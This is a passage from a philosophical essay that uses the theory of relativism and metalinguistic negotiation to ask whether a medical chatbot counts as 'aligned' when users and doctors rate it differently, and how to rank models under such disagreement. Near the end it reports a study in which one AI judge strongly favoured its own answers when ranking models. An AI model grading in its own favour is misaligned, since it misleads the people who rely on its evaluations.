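MacFarlane's evidence about retraction consists mostly of his own judgments about what people would say. Philosophers have since asked larger groups of people, but about words like "tasty" and "might" rather than "aligned".

In *Epistemic Modals and Context*, Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin (2014) gave participants stories in which speakers claim that something might be the case. In one, a speaker says that a man might be in a certain city, which is reasonable given what she knows, and then learns that he is somewhere else. Participants were more willing to agree that she could appropriately take back her claim than that the claim was false. This weakens MacFarlane's use of retraction as evidence about truth, which requires inferring that people think a claim was false from the fact that they would take it back. It doesn't refute his retraction rule, since he allows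 people to retract claims that are true.

In *Predicates of Personal Taste* (2021), Markus Kneer reports three experiments in which more than 740 participants judged a taste claim made by someone whose tastes later changed. Relativism predicts that the earlier claim is now false and that the speaker has to retract it. Participants didn't generally respond that way, and their answers fit contextualism better. His *Contextualism versus Relativism* (2022) describes four more experiments, with over 700 participants, that support the same conclusion.

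In *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates* (2020), Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou found that participants' judgments of an earlier taste claim depended on whether the speaker had gone from liking the food to disliking it or the other way round. Participants didn't consistently use either the speaker's old standard or the new one. Neither simple contextualism nor simple relativism predicts this difference.

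If people don't reliably retract claims about food when their tastes change, we have little reason to expect the company to retract its announcement because it changed panels. Experimenters could easily test this directly by describing the company's change of panel, varying the reason for it, and asking participants both whether the old announcement was true and whether the company should withdraw it.

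### Wright's challenge

Crispin Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity*, raises a difficulty that would remain even if people did retract. He asks what ordinary speakers could do that would show they were following relativist rules. They have only the word "true", with no separate word for an assertion that was accurate from someone else's position, so they can't tell us that Ada and Ben are both correct in the relativist's sense. The evidence has to come from how they make, challenge and withdraw claims.

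Wright grants that retraction may help to separate relativism from contextualism, but people also retract claims for ordinary reasons. He imagines a climber on a misty ridge who sees a peak and says, "That could be the summit." The climber later learns from a map that the summit isn't visible from that part of the ridge, and says, "I was wrong." The new information undermines the original evidence, so we don't need relative truth to explain the retraction. A speaker would show distinctively relativist behaviour by withdrawing a claim while recognising that its original support wasn't misleading.

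The company that turns from the public to hospitals is a case of this kind. It counted the users' approvals correctly and has learned nothing new about M. If people still insisted that it withdraw the announcement, that would be the behaviour Wright asks relativists to find. An invariantist would expect them to demand withdrawal only if the users turned out to have missed something.

Wright also thinks MacFarlane overlooks an alternative, which Wright calls minimalism. A minimalist describes when people call something tasty and what leads them to take it back, without using a special notion of truth. You might withdraw praise for a pâté because you had just brushed your teeth, because nobody else likes it, or because you learned how the producers treat the geese. Such reasons reflect our interest in tastes that are stable, shareable and morally acceptable. A minimalist about "aligned" could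 similarly list reasons for withdrawing a claim of alignment, such as hurried raters, an unrepresentative panel or dangerous errors that the raters missed. Wright asks what relative truth would still explain if we had a description of the practice, an account of its purpose, and an ordinary theory of how words combine into sentences.

MacFarlane's work from before Wright's paper suggests a two-part reply. The first part concerns whether relative truth makes sense. In MacFarlane's 2005 account, someone who asserts something commits to withdrawing it if it proves untrue, perhaps to justifying it when challenged, and perhaps to accepting some responsibility if others rely on it. We can imagine a community whose members judge untruth by the standards they hold when an assertion is challenged, rather than those they held when they made it. MacFarlane admits that such open-ended commitments might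 seem rash, but says that people could still make them. This shows that a language with relative truth is possible.

MacFarlane follows Michael Dummett in holding that anyone who explains meaning through truth conditions must also say how those conditions govern the use of sentences. His two rules let him use a single statement of when the proposition is true to derive both when Ada may call M aligned and when she must retract that claim. A minimalist has to describe these two patterns separately. MacFarlane's account would have an advantage here if people retracted claims as his rule predicts, but the experiments on taste suggest that they often don't.

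### Boghossian's dilemma

Boghossian doubts that relativism can keep both the faultlessness and the disagreement. Boghossian imagines that Dora believes health care coverage ought to be universal and Norma denies it. Each belief is true by its owner's moral standards, and both women know this. Building on an argument by the philosopher Mark Richard, he asks how Dora should regard Norma's belief. The argument works the same way for Ada and Ben:

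1. Ada judges that M is aligned, so she must also judge that it is true that M is aligned.
2. She must then judge that Ben's denial is false.
3. Anyone who judges a belief to be false must judge that the person who holds it has made a mistake.
4. Ada must therefore judge that Ben has made a mistake, and she can't regard their disagreement as faultless.

If relativists accept this argument, Ada has to treat Ben's standard as mistaken too, because he makes no error in reasoning from it. She would have to say the same about any other standard that conflicted with her verdict. There would then be one correct standard for M and no reason to deny that "M is aligned" is simply true by that standard, so relativism would have become invariantism.

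Relativists can avoid this result by rejecting step 3 and saying that a belief is a mistake only if it is false by the believer's own standard, which Ben's isn't. Boghossian thinks Ada and Ben then no longer disagree. If Ada regards Ben's standard as no less correct than hers and knows that his claim is true by it, Boghossian thinks they conflict no more than someone who says "It is morning" in the morning and someone who says "It is afternoon" in the afternoon.

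MacFarlane answers Richard by rejecting step 3, and his account of accuracy also offers a way to resist Boghossian's comparison. Ada can call Ben's belief false and inaccurate while granting that he followed the rules for belief and assertion, which require him to use his own standard. Their dispute still differs from the remarks about morning and afternoon, because assessor relativism holds that nobody can count both Ada's claim and Ben's denial as accurate. Anyone can count both remarks as accurate at any time of day, since each was about the time when it was made.

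This reply makes the position consistent, but it depends on a claim about standards that suits food better than medical advice. MacFarlane accepts that a relativist can't regard another person's taste as more likely than her own to favour foods that really are tasty, though she can still think it is more refined or gives the other person more pleasure. Similarly, if Ada were a relativist, she couldn't say, while she relied on the users, that the doctors were better at telling whether M was aligned. But people who rely on one panel often suspect that another would notice more. Ada might use the users' ratings because they are cheap to collect and admit that doctors would catch errors the users miss. She would then be treating the users' approval as evidence of alignment, which the doctors might be better at detecting, and an invariantist could easily explain what she meant.

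### If both of them became relativists

Ada and Ben both know all the figures, so their dispute may look pointless once they also accept relativism. Moruzzi examines a similar case in *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement*. Ann says that a cappuccino tastes good, and Mary says that it is horrible. Linda then persuades them both that relativism is the best account of their dispute. Moruzzi first concludes that Ann doesn't have to withdraw her claim, even though she now admits that it is false by Mary's standard. MacFarlane's rule requires her to withdraw only what is untrue by her own standard, and learning about Mary's taste hasn't changed that standard.

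Moruzzi thinks the more serious problem is that the relativist account leaves out the purpose of disagreeing. People who disagree normally try to reach agreement by reasoning or by inspecting the facts. Ann and Mary have both tasted the same cappuccino, so it isn't clear what further fact could settle their disagreement.

MacFarlane had suggested that such disputes serve a different purpose, to bring people's standards closer together. We want others to laugh at our jokes, and arguing about whether a joke is funny puts pressure on them to share our sense of humour. If people said only "That joke amused me," they would have less to argue about and less reason to change. Ada and Ben have a practical reason to want a shared standard, because the developer can't sell M to the hospital until they agree on what M has to do. But Ben probably won't start relying on the users just because Ada keeps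 saying "M is aligned." She would have to give him reasons to trust the users' judgment of medical advice, and he could answer with examples of errors they missed. They would then be arguing about who should judge M, or perhaps about how people should use the word "aligned", a kind of dispute that philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation.

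## What the two sides still disagree about

Suppose Ada and Ben agree that M is aligned for the users but not for the doctors. They may still disagree about four things, and people can argue about any of them by arguing over whether M is "aligned".

| Subject of the dispute | Ada's view | Ben's view | How they could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a pool would say | The doctors would approve of M's answers about children's medicines, which the test left out | They would reject them | Ask the doctors |
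| Which pool should count | The users, because they live with the advice | The doctors, because they recognise dangerous doses | Partly by checking which errors each pool misses |
| What "aligned" should mean | Approved by the people a model serves | Approved by people qualified to judge its answers | Agree on a usage |
| Which model to deploy | M | N | The hospital decides |

Settling one of these disputes need not settle the others. Ada could agree that the hospital should deploy N, which passes with both panels, and still insist that M should be called "aligned". Or she could let Ben reserve the word for models that doctors approve, and keep arguing that the hospital should deploy M because patients prefer it.

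Ada and Ben can test whether they disagree only about the word "aligned" by continuing the argument without it. If Ada still wants M in the hospital and Ben still doesn't, they disagree about more than the word.

### Disagreement without a shared meaning

Philosophers often infer that speakers who disagree mean the same thing by their words. The objection that contextualism cannot account for the disagreement between Ada and Ben relies on this inference. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) reject it in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. They hold that people disagree when they accept things that conflict, such as incompatible beliefs or plans, regardless of how their words express the conflict.

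Suppose one person says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and another replies, "No, there are two." On a common theory of number words, the first sentence strictly means that there is at least one proton, and the second that there are at least two. Both sentences are then true, since the nucleus has exactly two protons. But the speakers still disagree, because the first believes, and conveys, that there is exactly one.

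The helium speakers mean the same things by their words. Plunkett and Sundell start from an observation by the linguist Chris Barker to show that people can also disagree while meaning different things. At a party where everyone can see how tall the physicist Richard Feynman is, a visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, and someone answers, "Feynman is tall." The visitor learns something about the local standard, not about Feynman's height. Speakers can also use a word this way to recommend a standard. Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute between competing recommendations a metalinguistic negotiation.

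For example, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. Both have tasted it and agree about how hot it is, but Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't. Each is right by their own threshold, but they disagree about which threshold to use. The choice matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree to call a dish spicy.

The meaning of "spicy" varies with context, but people can also negotiate over the meanings of words that don't seem to vary in this way. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides knew what the horse had won. One side used "athlete" for animals as well as people, and the other only for people. Plunkett and Sundell think the two sides were arguing about which concept the word should express.

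Suppose two people in a policy debate define "torture" differently. One follows the United Nations and counts any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. The first says that waterboarding is torture, and the second denies it. Even if each is right by their own definition, they still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

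Plunkett and Sundell extend the analysis to Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons about a planet where people use moral words for a different property. Suppose that Bob, from Earth, uses "morally right" to mean that an act maximises total welfare, while Chris, from Twin Earth, uses it to mean that an act conforms to Kant's basic principle of duty. Bob says that lying to make people happier is often right, and Chris says that it never is. They disagree about which concept people should use in deciding how to live, and they already did before they met.

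On this analysis, Ada and Ben can both speak truly, as contextualists hold. But through the way she uses "aligned", Ada also conveys that people should apply the word to M, and Ben likewise conveys that they shouldn't. Nobody can follow both recommendations in the same contract. Contextualists can therefore explain why Ben says "No" without assuming that one of them asserts a proposition the other denies. Sundell and Plunkett say in *Metalinguistic Negotiation* that this kind of analysis seriously undermines central arguments for theories on which truth depends on the assessor.

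Bob and Chris also suggest how contextualists could explain disagreement between a developer and a hospital that publish opposite verdicts without reading each other's reports. The developer and the hospital may have conflicting views about which standard buyers should use.

Ada might protest that she is arguing about M, not about a word. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error*, Plunkett and Sundell (2021) accept that many speakers would strongly resist their description, but they don't think this refutes it, because people can be mistaken about how their own language works. Ada's protest is also partly right, because she may care about the word only because of what follows from applying it. If the hospital's rules allow it to buy only "aligned" chatbots, it can buy M only if the word is used in a way that covers M.

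### The infatuated critic

Marques (2017) argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word is neither sufficient nor necessary for a dispute about value. She mainly argues against Sundell's later proposal that all disputes about beauty and taste are metalinguistic.

Marques imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who cares only about money and fame. He has always refused to praise a painter whose work is exceptional. Then she seduces him, and he is so infatuated that he writes that her painting is beautiful. His reasons for using the word come from his own interests and have nothing to do with the painting. Marques concludes that if a negotiation over "beautiful" can depend on reasons like these, it isn't enough for a dispute about aesthetic value.

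To show that negotiation isn't necessary either, she describes two people who agree about all the formal features of a painting but disagree about whether it is beautiful. They don't have to be in the same conversation or share a goal, and neither has to want anyone to use "beautiful" differently.

Suppose a hospital manager who owns shares in Ada's company argues that the users' approval should be enough for M to count as "aligned". He and Ben are negotiating over the word, but the manager's reasons have nothing to do with patients. And if Ada and Ben agreed to use "aligned" only for the doctors' verdict, they could still disagree about whether M's advice was good for the people who received it.

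Plunkett and Sundell's reply to a different critic answers part of this. Herman Cappelen objected that their theory portrays people as caring more about words than they really do. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, Plunkett and Sundell respond by distinguishing the disagreement that an exchange immediately expresses from the speakers' other disagreements, which the speakers often care about more. Ada and Ben can therefore negotiate over "aligned" and also disagree about patients' welfare, and the second disagreement can outlast the first.

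Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, add that people negotiate over words for many reasons, such as to bully an opponent, show which group they belong to or pass the time. Their theory therefore allows for the critic and the manager. They also say they have generally tried to show only that a metalinguistic analysis is plausible for various disputes, so they can accept that some disputes about value work differently. Sundell's more ambitious claim about beauty and taste is still vulnerable to Marques's second argument.

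These replies protect the theory by limiting what it explains. Marques wants to know what makes a dispute one about beauty, and negotiation over a word doesn't explain that. Similarly, Ben's dispute with Ada is about patients' safety because of the reasons he gives for trusting the doctors. The manager could defend a usage of "aligned" just as persistently without caring about safety.

### Disagreement in attitude

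Plunkett and Sundell separate the topic of a dispute from the motive for having it. In their example, Martha and George argue about whether Subarus are good cars. The topic is the quality of Subarus, but they argue about it because they have to buy a car together.

In the 1930s and 1940s, the philosopher Charles Stevenson called such conflicts disagreements in attitude. People disagree in belief if they hold opposed beliefs, and in attitude if they want or favour opposed things. If Martha wants the Subaru and George doesn't, they disagree in attitude even if they believe the same things about its price and reliability. Ada and Ben also agree on every figure, but Ada wants the hospital to deploy M and Ben wants to prevent it. Accepting the relativized claims doesn't change what either of them wants.

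Stevenson also noticed that people use definitions to change attitudes. In his view, a word such as "good" has emotive meaning as well as criteria for applying it, and speakers try to change the criteria while keeping the emotive meaning. "Aligned" has favourable associations, and if Ada can persuade the hospital that it means "approved by users", M acquires them without any change in its answers. Plunkett and Sundell think Stevenson noticed something important, but they don't assume that words have emotive meaning, and they think people negotiate over many other aspects of meaning too.

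Evidence can still resolve a disagreement in attitude if the attitudes depend on beliefs. Ada might stop wanting the hospital to use M if she learned that the users had approved several answers recommending fatal doses. But if she knows about the errors and thinks faster help is worth the risk, more evidence of the same kind may not change what she wants.

Whether Ben's objection gives Ada a reason to reconsider also depends on what kind of disagreement they have. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, considers friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and another gets $45, so both should check their sums. But learning that somebody else dislikes licorice needn't make anyone reconsider liking it. Sodoma holds that moral disagreements between communities give people more reason to reconsider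 than disagreements about taste do, though perhaps less than disagreements about sums. Relativists can explain this better, Sodoma argues, through metalinguistic negotiation than by treating such disagreements as always faultless. Ada's claim may be true by her own standard even if that standard is a poor one for judging medical advice. Ben's objection then gives her a reason to reconsider the standard, even if she has counted the users' approvals correctly.

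### Experiments on disagreement without error

*Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, by Khoo and Knobe, reports three experiments on whether ordinary people think that two speakers can disagree without either being incorrect. Participants read about Dylan, who buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a passerby at random. Depending on the version, Jim's classmate, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim overhears and answers, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong."

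In the first experiment, some of the 248 participants rated how much they agreed that it was appropriate for Jim to say "No", and the others rated how much they agreed that at least one of the two judgments had to be incorrect. In the second, 521 participants read the story without the word "No" and were asked directly whether the speakers disagreed. The third, with 299 participants, repeated the extraterrestrial version of the first and added a factual dispute, in which an extraterrestrial says that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

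| Experiment | Whom Jim contradicts | They disagree, or "No" is appropriate | At least one must be incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classmate | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | Amazonian | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | Extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Classmate | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Amazonian | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Extraterrestrial | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | Extraterrestrial, about Dylan | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | Extraterrestrial, about Napoleon | 5.6 | 5.2 |

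People thought that Jim and the extraterrestrial disagreed about Dylan, but they were much less sure that one of them had to be incorrect. Their ratings of whether the two disagreed and whether one had to be incorrect did not differ significantly in the Napoleon case. Khoo and Knobe conclude that a theory of moral language should allow some disagreements in which neither speaker has to be incorrect.

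The results weaken a familiar argument for relativism. MacFarlane treats "no" and "I disagree" as signs that two speakers are asserting and denying the same thing. But participants approved of Jim's "No" about equally in all three versions of the first experiment, while their belief that somebody had to be wrong fell as the speakers' backgrounds diverged. Ben's "No, it isn't" is therefore weak evidence that he and Ada are disputing a single proposition.

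Even the lowest average, 3.7, is close to the midpoint, so the averages don't show that most people reject the idea that someone must be incorrect. Participants may have been unsure, or some may have agreed strongly while others disagreed strongly. When Jim contradicted a classmate, people tended to think that one of the two had to be incorrect. Ada and Ben are more like classmates than visitors from different planets, although they openly rely on different panels. The experiments also concern a stabbing, and people may judge a pass mark differently.

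Khoo and Knobe propose that people disagree when they make conflicting proposals about how their conversation should continue. If Cody says, "Let's get a coffee," and Sally answers, "No, let's get a beer," they disagree although neither has said anything true or false. Similarly, when Ada calls M aligned in front of the hospital's board, she is proposing that the board treat it as settled that M is aligned, and Ben is rejecting that proposal. This explanation doesn't require them to be negotiating over how to use the word "aligned", so it can also cover cases where Plunkett and Sundell's account seems strained.

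### One hospital, one policy

The hospital can believe both relativized claims, but it can't both put M on its website and keep M off it. Relativizing the policy as well wouldn't help. If someone told the board that deploying M was right by the users' standard and wrong by the doctors', the board would still have to choose whether to deploy it.

The hospital can avoid choosing between the panels by deploying N, which both approve of. But suppose N doesn't work in the languages many patients speak, so the hospital has to choose between M and no chatbot. It then has to give priority to either the users' verdict, by deploying M, or the doctors', by rejecting it. Postponing the decision isn't neutral either, because patients will look for advice elsewhere in the meantime.

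A hospital can sometimes avoid a single policy by offering different models to different people. It could give some patients a chatbot that answers briefly and others one that explains everything. Plunkett and Sundell describe a similar case, in which an estate agent helps a couple find a house in a "walkable" neighbourhood. The agent and the couple settle on a meaning of "walkable" that suits the couple, and the agent can use a different one with the next client.

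City planners don't have this freedom. In another of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, the rules require every new development to include a certain share of "usable open space", and one plan meets the requirement only by counting a patch of grass behind a dumpster. The planners have to approve or reject the plan, so they need one standard of usability for everyone in the city, including the developer, although they don't expect other cities to adopt it.

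Giving M to the patients and N to the doctors would misread the doctors' ratings. The doctors were judging M's answers as advice to patients, not choosing a chatbot for themselves. They rejected 39% of those answers, which are no better for the patients if the doctors use something else. The hospital could reply that informed adults may take risks with their own health. That is a serious argument for letting patients choose M, but the approval rates can't prove or refute it.

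The argument from free choice also fails when somebody else bears the risk. A parent may like M's quick answer about a dose of medicine, but the child is the one taking it. A user with an infectious disease may be pleased to hear that it is safe to go back to work, and may then infect colleagues. They never chose M, and perhaps neither panel consulted them.

The hospital could therefore let patients choose a chatbot's tone and the length of its answers while applying the same rules about doses and infection to every model. A single policy would then have less to cover, but somebody would still have to decide which choices affect only the person who makes them, and Ada and Ben may disagree about that too.

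### Has the disagreement only moved?

Critics can say that naming the evaluator resolves nothing, because Ada and Ben have only moved from arguing about M to arguing about who should judge it. Großmann presses this point by asking "aligned to what?" He separates three tasks: deciding what target an AI system should have, finding out what people want, and coping with changes in the target. The two panels' ratings help with finding out what people want, but they can't show whether the target should be the users' approval or the doctors'.

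Combining the panels doesn't remove the choice either. Großmann cites Baum and Slavkovik (2025), who argue that aggregating people's preferences can merely relocate normative choices, meaning choices about what ought to count. If Ada and Ben average the two approval rates, they still have to choose the weights, and their original disagreement can continue there. Ada might propose giving the users 65% of the weight, which lets M pass, while Ben proposes 50%, which doesn't.

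According to Großmann, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) accept that people have different values and propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that a single set of values is correct, but says the problem then becomes how to define a fair process.

Suppose the hospital appoints five patients and five doctors to a committee. All the patients vote to deploy M, and all the doctors vote against. The hospital rejects M if approval requires a majority, but deploys M if blocking requires one. The votes are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the tie rule that somebody chose.

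Großmann's reply shows that fairness needs a definition, but people may disagree less about fairness than about M. Ada and Ben might easily agree that nobody with shares in the developer should sit on the committee. They might also agree that doctors should judge the doses and patients should judge whether the answers are clear. Moving the argument to the procedure helps if they can agree on more about the procedure than about the model.

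It helps less if everybody can see which procedure favours M, because Ada will then support a rule that admits M and Ben will support one that keeps it out. The hospital could reduce this problem by choosing the procedure before it collects any ratings and using the same procedure for every chatbot it considers over the next five years. Ada would then have to consider that her company's next model might please the doctors more than the users.

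### Who decides who judges?

Somebody has to appoint the committee, and somebody has to decide who may appoint it. This regress need not prevent a decision, though it would if every decision required an earlier one about who was entitled to make it. The law and the hospital's own rules give its board the power to buy software. Anyone can ask whether the board ought to have that power, and sometimes people should, but the board doesn't have to answer every such question before it acts.

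The regress is more troubling for someone who thinks that every claim about who should judge is itself relative. Such a person has to complete each claim with another one:

- M is aligned for P.
- P should judge M, according to Q.
- Q should choose the judges, according to R.

Ada and Ben can agree on every line of this list and on any lines added to it. For example, they can agree that the users should judge M if we go by Ada's standard, and that the doctors should if we go by Ben's. But the board can't decide what to do from these claims alone. At some point it has to act on a claim that it accepts without adding "according to", such as that people who can't recognise a fatal dose shouldn't have the final say about doses. The board might be wrong about this and should listen to objections, but it has a reason for its choice that it wouldn't have if it picked a panel at random.

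Moving the disagreement to the choice of judges also makes some of it testable. Suppose the hospital adds 50 answers with known dosage errors to the set that the panels rate. The users accept 40 of them, and the doctors accept 4. Ada could then no longer reasonably defend the users as the only judges of doses, though the result wouldn't settle who should judge M's tone or how much risk patients may take. Neither she nor Ben had a reason to run such a test while they were only repeating that M was or wasn't aligned.

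The new argument can also be more bitter than the old one, because telling patients that M failed a test is easier than telling them that their judgment counts for less than a doctor's. But if the board chooses the doctors' judgment without saying so, patients may mistake its choice for a measurement and not realise there is anything to object to.

The model a hospital deploys may also change the judges it has chosen. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system influences the values by which people later evaluate it. If patients use M for a year, they may get used to its quick, confident answers and approve of more of them, even though M hasn't changed. Patients at a hospital that deployed N might come to prefer caution. The board's choice of model would then partly determine how patients judge models later. Dai and Xiao (2025) think that people can manage conflicting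 objectives together without resolving the conflict. Großmann replies that this requires normative choices for as long as the system is in use. A hospital that reviewed M every year could include raters who had never used it. If approval of M rose among regular users but not among these newcomers, the hospital would have reason to suspect that its patients had changed and M had not improved.

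## Ranking two models when the raters differ

A hospital can sometimes choose between two chatbots without settling who should judge them. The users and the doctors disagree about whether M passes, but both panels approve more of M's answers than of K's. If the hospital had to buy one of the two, Ada and Ben could both recommend M and still disagree about whether it is aligned.

### Comparisons that every pool shares

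A comparison is robust if every pool under consideration agrees on it:

A ranks robustly above B if a_P(A) > a_P(B) for every pool P in the set.

With the users and the doctors as the set, two of the three pairs have a robust ranking.

| Pair | Users | Doctors | Robust ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and K | M leads by 14 points | M leads by 6 points | M above K |
| N and K | N leads by 8 points | N leads by 24 points | N above K |
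| M and N | M leads by 6 points | N leads by 18 points | None |

Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a strict partial order. No model ranks above itself, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C, because every pool's approval is higher for A than for B and higher for B than for C. The order is partial because it can leave some pairs unranked. For example, M and N both rank above K, but neither ranks above the other.

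Two models can be unranked without being equally good. If M and N were exactly equal, any improvement to M would put it ahead. But suppose an update raises M's approval by one point with each panel, to 85% and 62%. The doctors still prefer N by 17 points, so the pair remains unranked.

Robust comparisons depend on the test questions and on which pools are in the set, but not on the pass mark. If the hospital raised the pass mark to 90%, all three models would fail, but M and N would still rank above K. As with supervaluation, adding a pool can remove a result but can't create one. For example, adding the herbal enthusiasts, who approve 10% of N's answers and 80% of K's, would leave N and K unranked.

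If we use the pass mark again, we can sometimes rank two models that the approval rates leave unranked. N passes with both panels, while M passes only with the users. If only passing matters, N ties with M among the users and beats it with the other panel, which is a good reason to rank N first. Ada can resist this only by arguing that M's extra six points from the users still count when both models have passed with them.

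A partial order is often enough to act on. The hospital can rule out K today and keep arguing about M and N. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, follow the economist Amartya Sen in arguing that incomplete rankings can lead to practical solutions when people don't fully agree, for example about how to respond to a pandemic. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) applies the same idea to optimizers, which are programs that search for the best solution to a problem. It treats two optimizers as incomparable when each is better on a different measure, instead of ranking them all in a single list.

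### Forcing a complete ranking

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no procedure for turning individual preferences into a collective ordering satisfies certain apparently reasonable assumptions. This is a serious problem for voting, which seems an obvious way to produce the complete list that buyers usually want.

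Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the theorem to AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They treat each measure of performance as a voter. With at least two voters and three models, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of rankings from the voters
- produce a complete ranking that never contradicts itself
- put A above B whenever every voter does
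- prevent any one voter from always deciding the result
- compare A with B without regard to where the voters put C

Their example uses three older models and a set of logic questions. GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but in one subject, adding a weaker model, Llama-2, reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5, although neither had changed.

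Robust comparison avoids both problems by leaving some pairs unranked. It doesn't rank GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, because the measures conflict on every pair. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark proved that if a collective ranking may be incomplete, there is a group whose unanimous strict preferences decide it. A pair stays unranked when two members of this group have opposite strict preferences. If the group contains both the users and the doctors, M and N are unranked. If it contains only the doctors, N ranks above M. The theorem doesn't determine which group the hospital should choose.

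Complete rankings are still possible when the voters' preferences have enough structure. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works if the models can be placed on a line where each voter has one favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it. For instance, chatbots might range from bold to cautious, and patients might differ only in how cautious they want a chatbot to be. This structure wouldn't help if the two panels each had one vote, because they would still split one to one over M and N.

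### The crossing point

The hospital could instead combine the panels into a mixed pool. If users supply a share w of the weight and doctors supply the rest, the approval rates in percent are:

- M: 84w + 61(1 − w) = 61 + 23w
- N: 78w + 79(1 − w) = 79 − w

M leads when 61 + 23w > 79 − w, which simplifies to 24w > 18, or w > 0.75. So M comes first only if users have more than three-quarters of the weight. (It is a coincidence that the pass mark is also 75%.)

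| Users' share of the weight | M | N | K | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 78.5% | 62.5% | N |
| 70% | 77.1% | 78.3% | 65.5% | N |
| 75% | 78.25% | 78.25% | 66.25% | M and N tie |
| 90% | 81.7% | 78.1% | 68.5% | M |

When users have between about 61% and 75% of the weight, the mixed pool rates M as aligned but still ranks N above it. By this pool's standard, Ada could therefore be right that M is aligned but wrong that it is better than N.

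K ranks last whatever the weights. M leads it by 6 + 8w points and N leads it by 24 − 16w, and both leads are positive for every w from 0 to 1. In general, a model that leads another in both pools also leads in any weighted average of them, so changing the weights cannot overturn a robust comparison. When two pools strictly disagree about a pair, as they do about M and N, some choice of weights reverses the order.

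*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks with several criteria in much the same way. Each set of weights produces its own ordering of the models, and an ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the organisers allow only one set. The paper also mentions tools that let people choose their own weights and recompute the ranking. Such a tool would show Ada and Ben that they have to settle whether users should get more than three-quarters of the weight.

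### Scores from different pools

Suppose Ada's company advertises that 84% of M's answers satisfied users, and N's developer advertises that 79% of N's answers satisfied doctors. A buyer who compares the two figures will put M five points ahead. But the five points mix a difference between models with a difference between panels, and there are two ways to separate them:

- Users prefer M to N by 6 points, and N scores 1 point lower with users than with doctors: 6 − 1 = 5.
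- Doctors prefer N to M by 18 points, and M scores 23 points higher with users than with doctors: −18 + 23 = 5.

The same gap could appear whether M or N is better, so it can't be used to rank them. Comparing scores from different panels can even reverse a ranking that both panels share. K's 70% from users looks better than M's 61% from doctors, although both panels prefer M to K.

The doctors' approval rate is 23 points lower than the users' for M's answers but one point higher for N's, so no single correction would make the two panels agree. Strictness alone doesn't explain this difference. If the doctors approved 10 points fewer of every model's answers, both panels would rank the models identically, and a buyer could correct for the gap.

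Real judges do differ in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI essay graders with trained human raters and found that a judge's severity matters when people use its scores as absolute measures. If there is a pass mark, for example, a model graded by a lenient judge may pass while an equally good model graded by a severe judge fails.

Panels may also answer different questions. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts rated physicians' answers 5.0 on average for accuracy, style and precision, while patients rated them 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for comprehensibility and 2.3 for emotional tone. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues likewise asked five physicians to rate chatbots' answers for accuracy, completeness and potential harm, among other things, and ten laypeople to rate the answers for trustworthiness, usefulness and clarity. A gap between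 such panels' ratings doesn't show that either panel would reject the other's verdict. The patients might accept that an answer is accurate and still find it hard to follow.

If everyone judges the same answers by the same criteria, these problems go away and any remaining disagreement is about the models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) did this with medical specialists and three AI judges. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which model was best but not about the order of the rest. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. If there were no ties, Gemini put about 73% of pairs of models in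 the specialists' order and GPT-5.5 only 40%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A hospital that used AI judges in place of specialists might still pick the best model but would have little reason to trust their choice of second best.

### How far rankings move between groups

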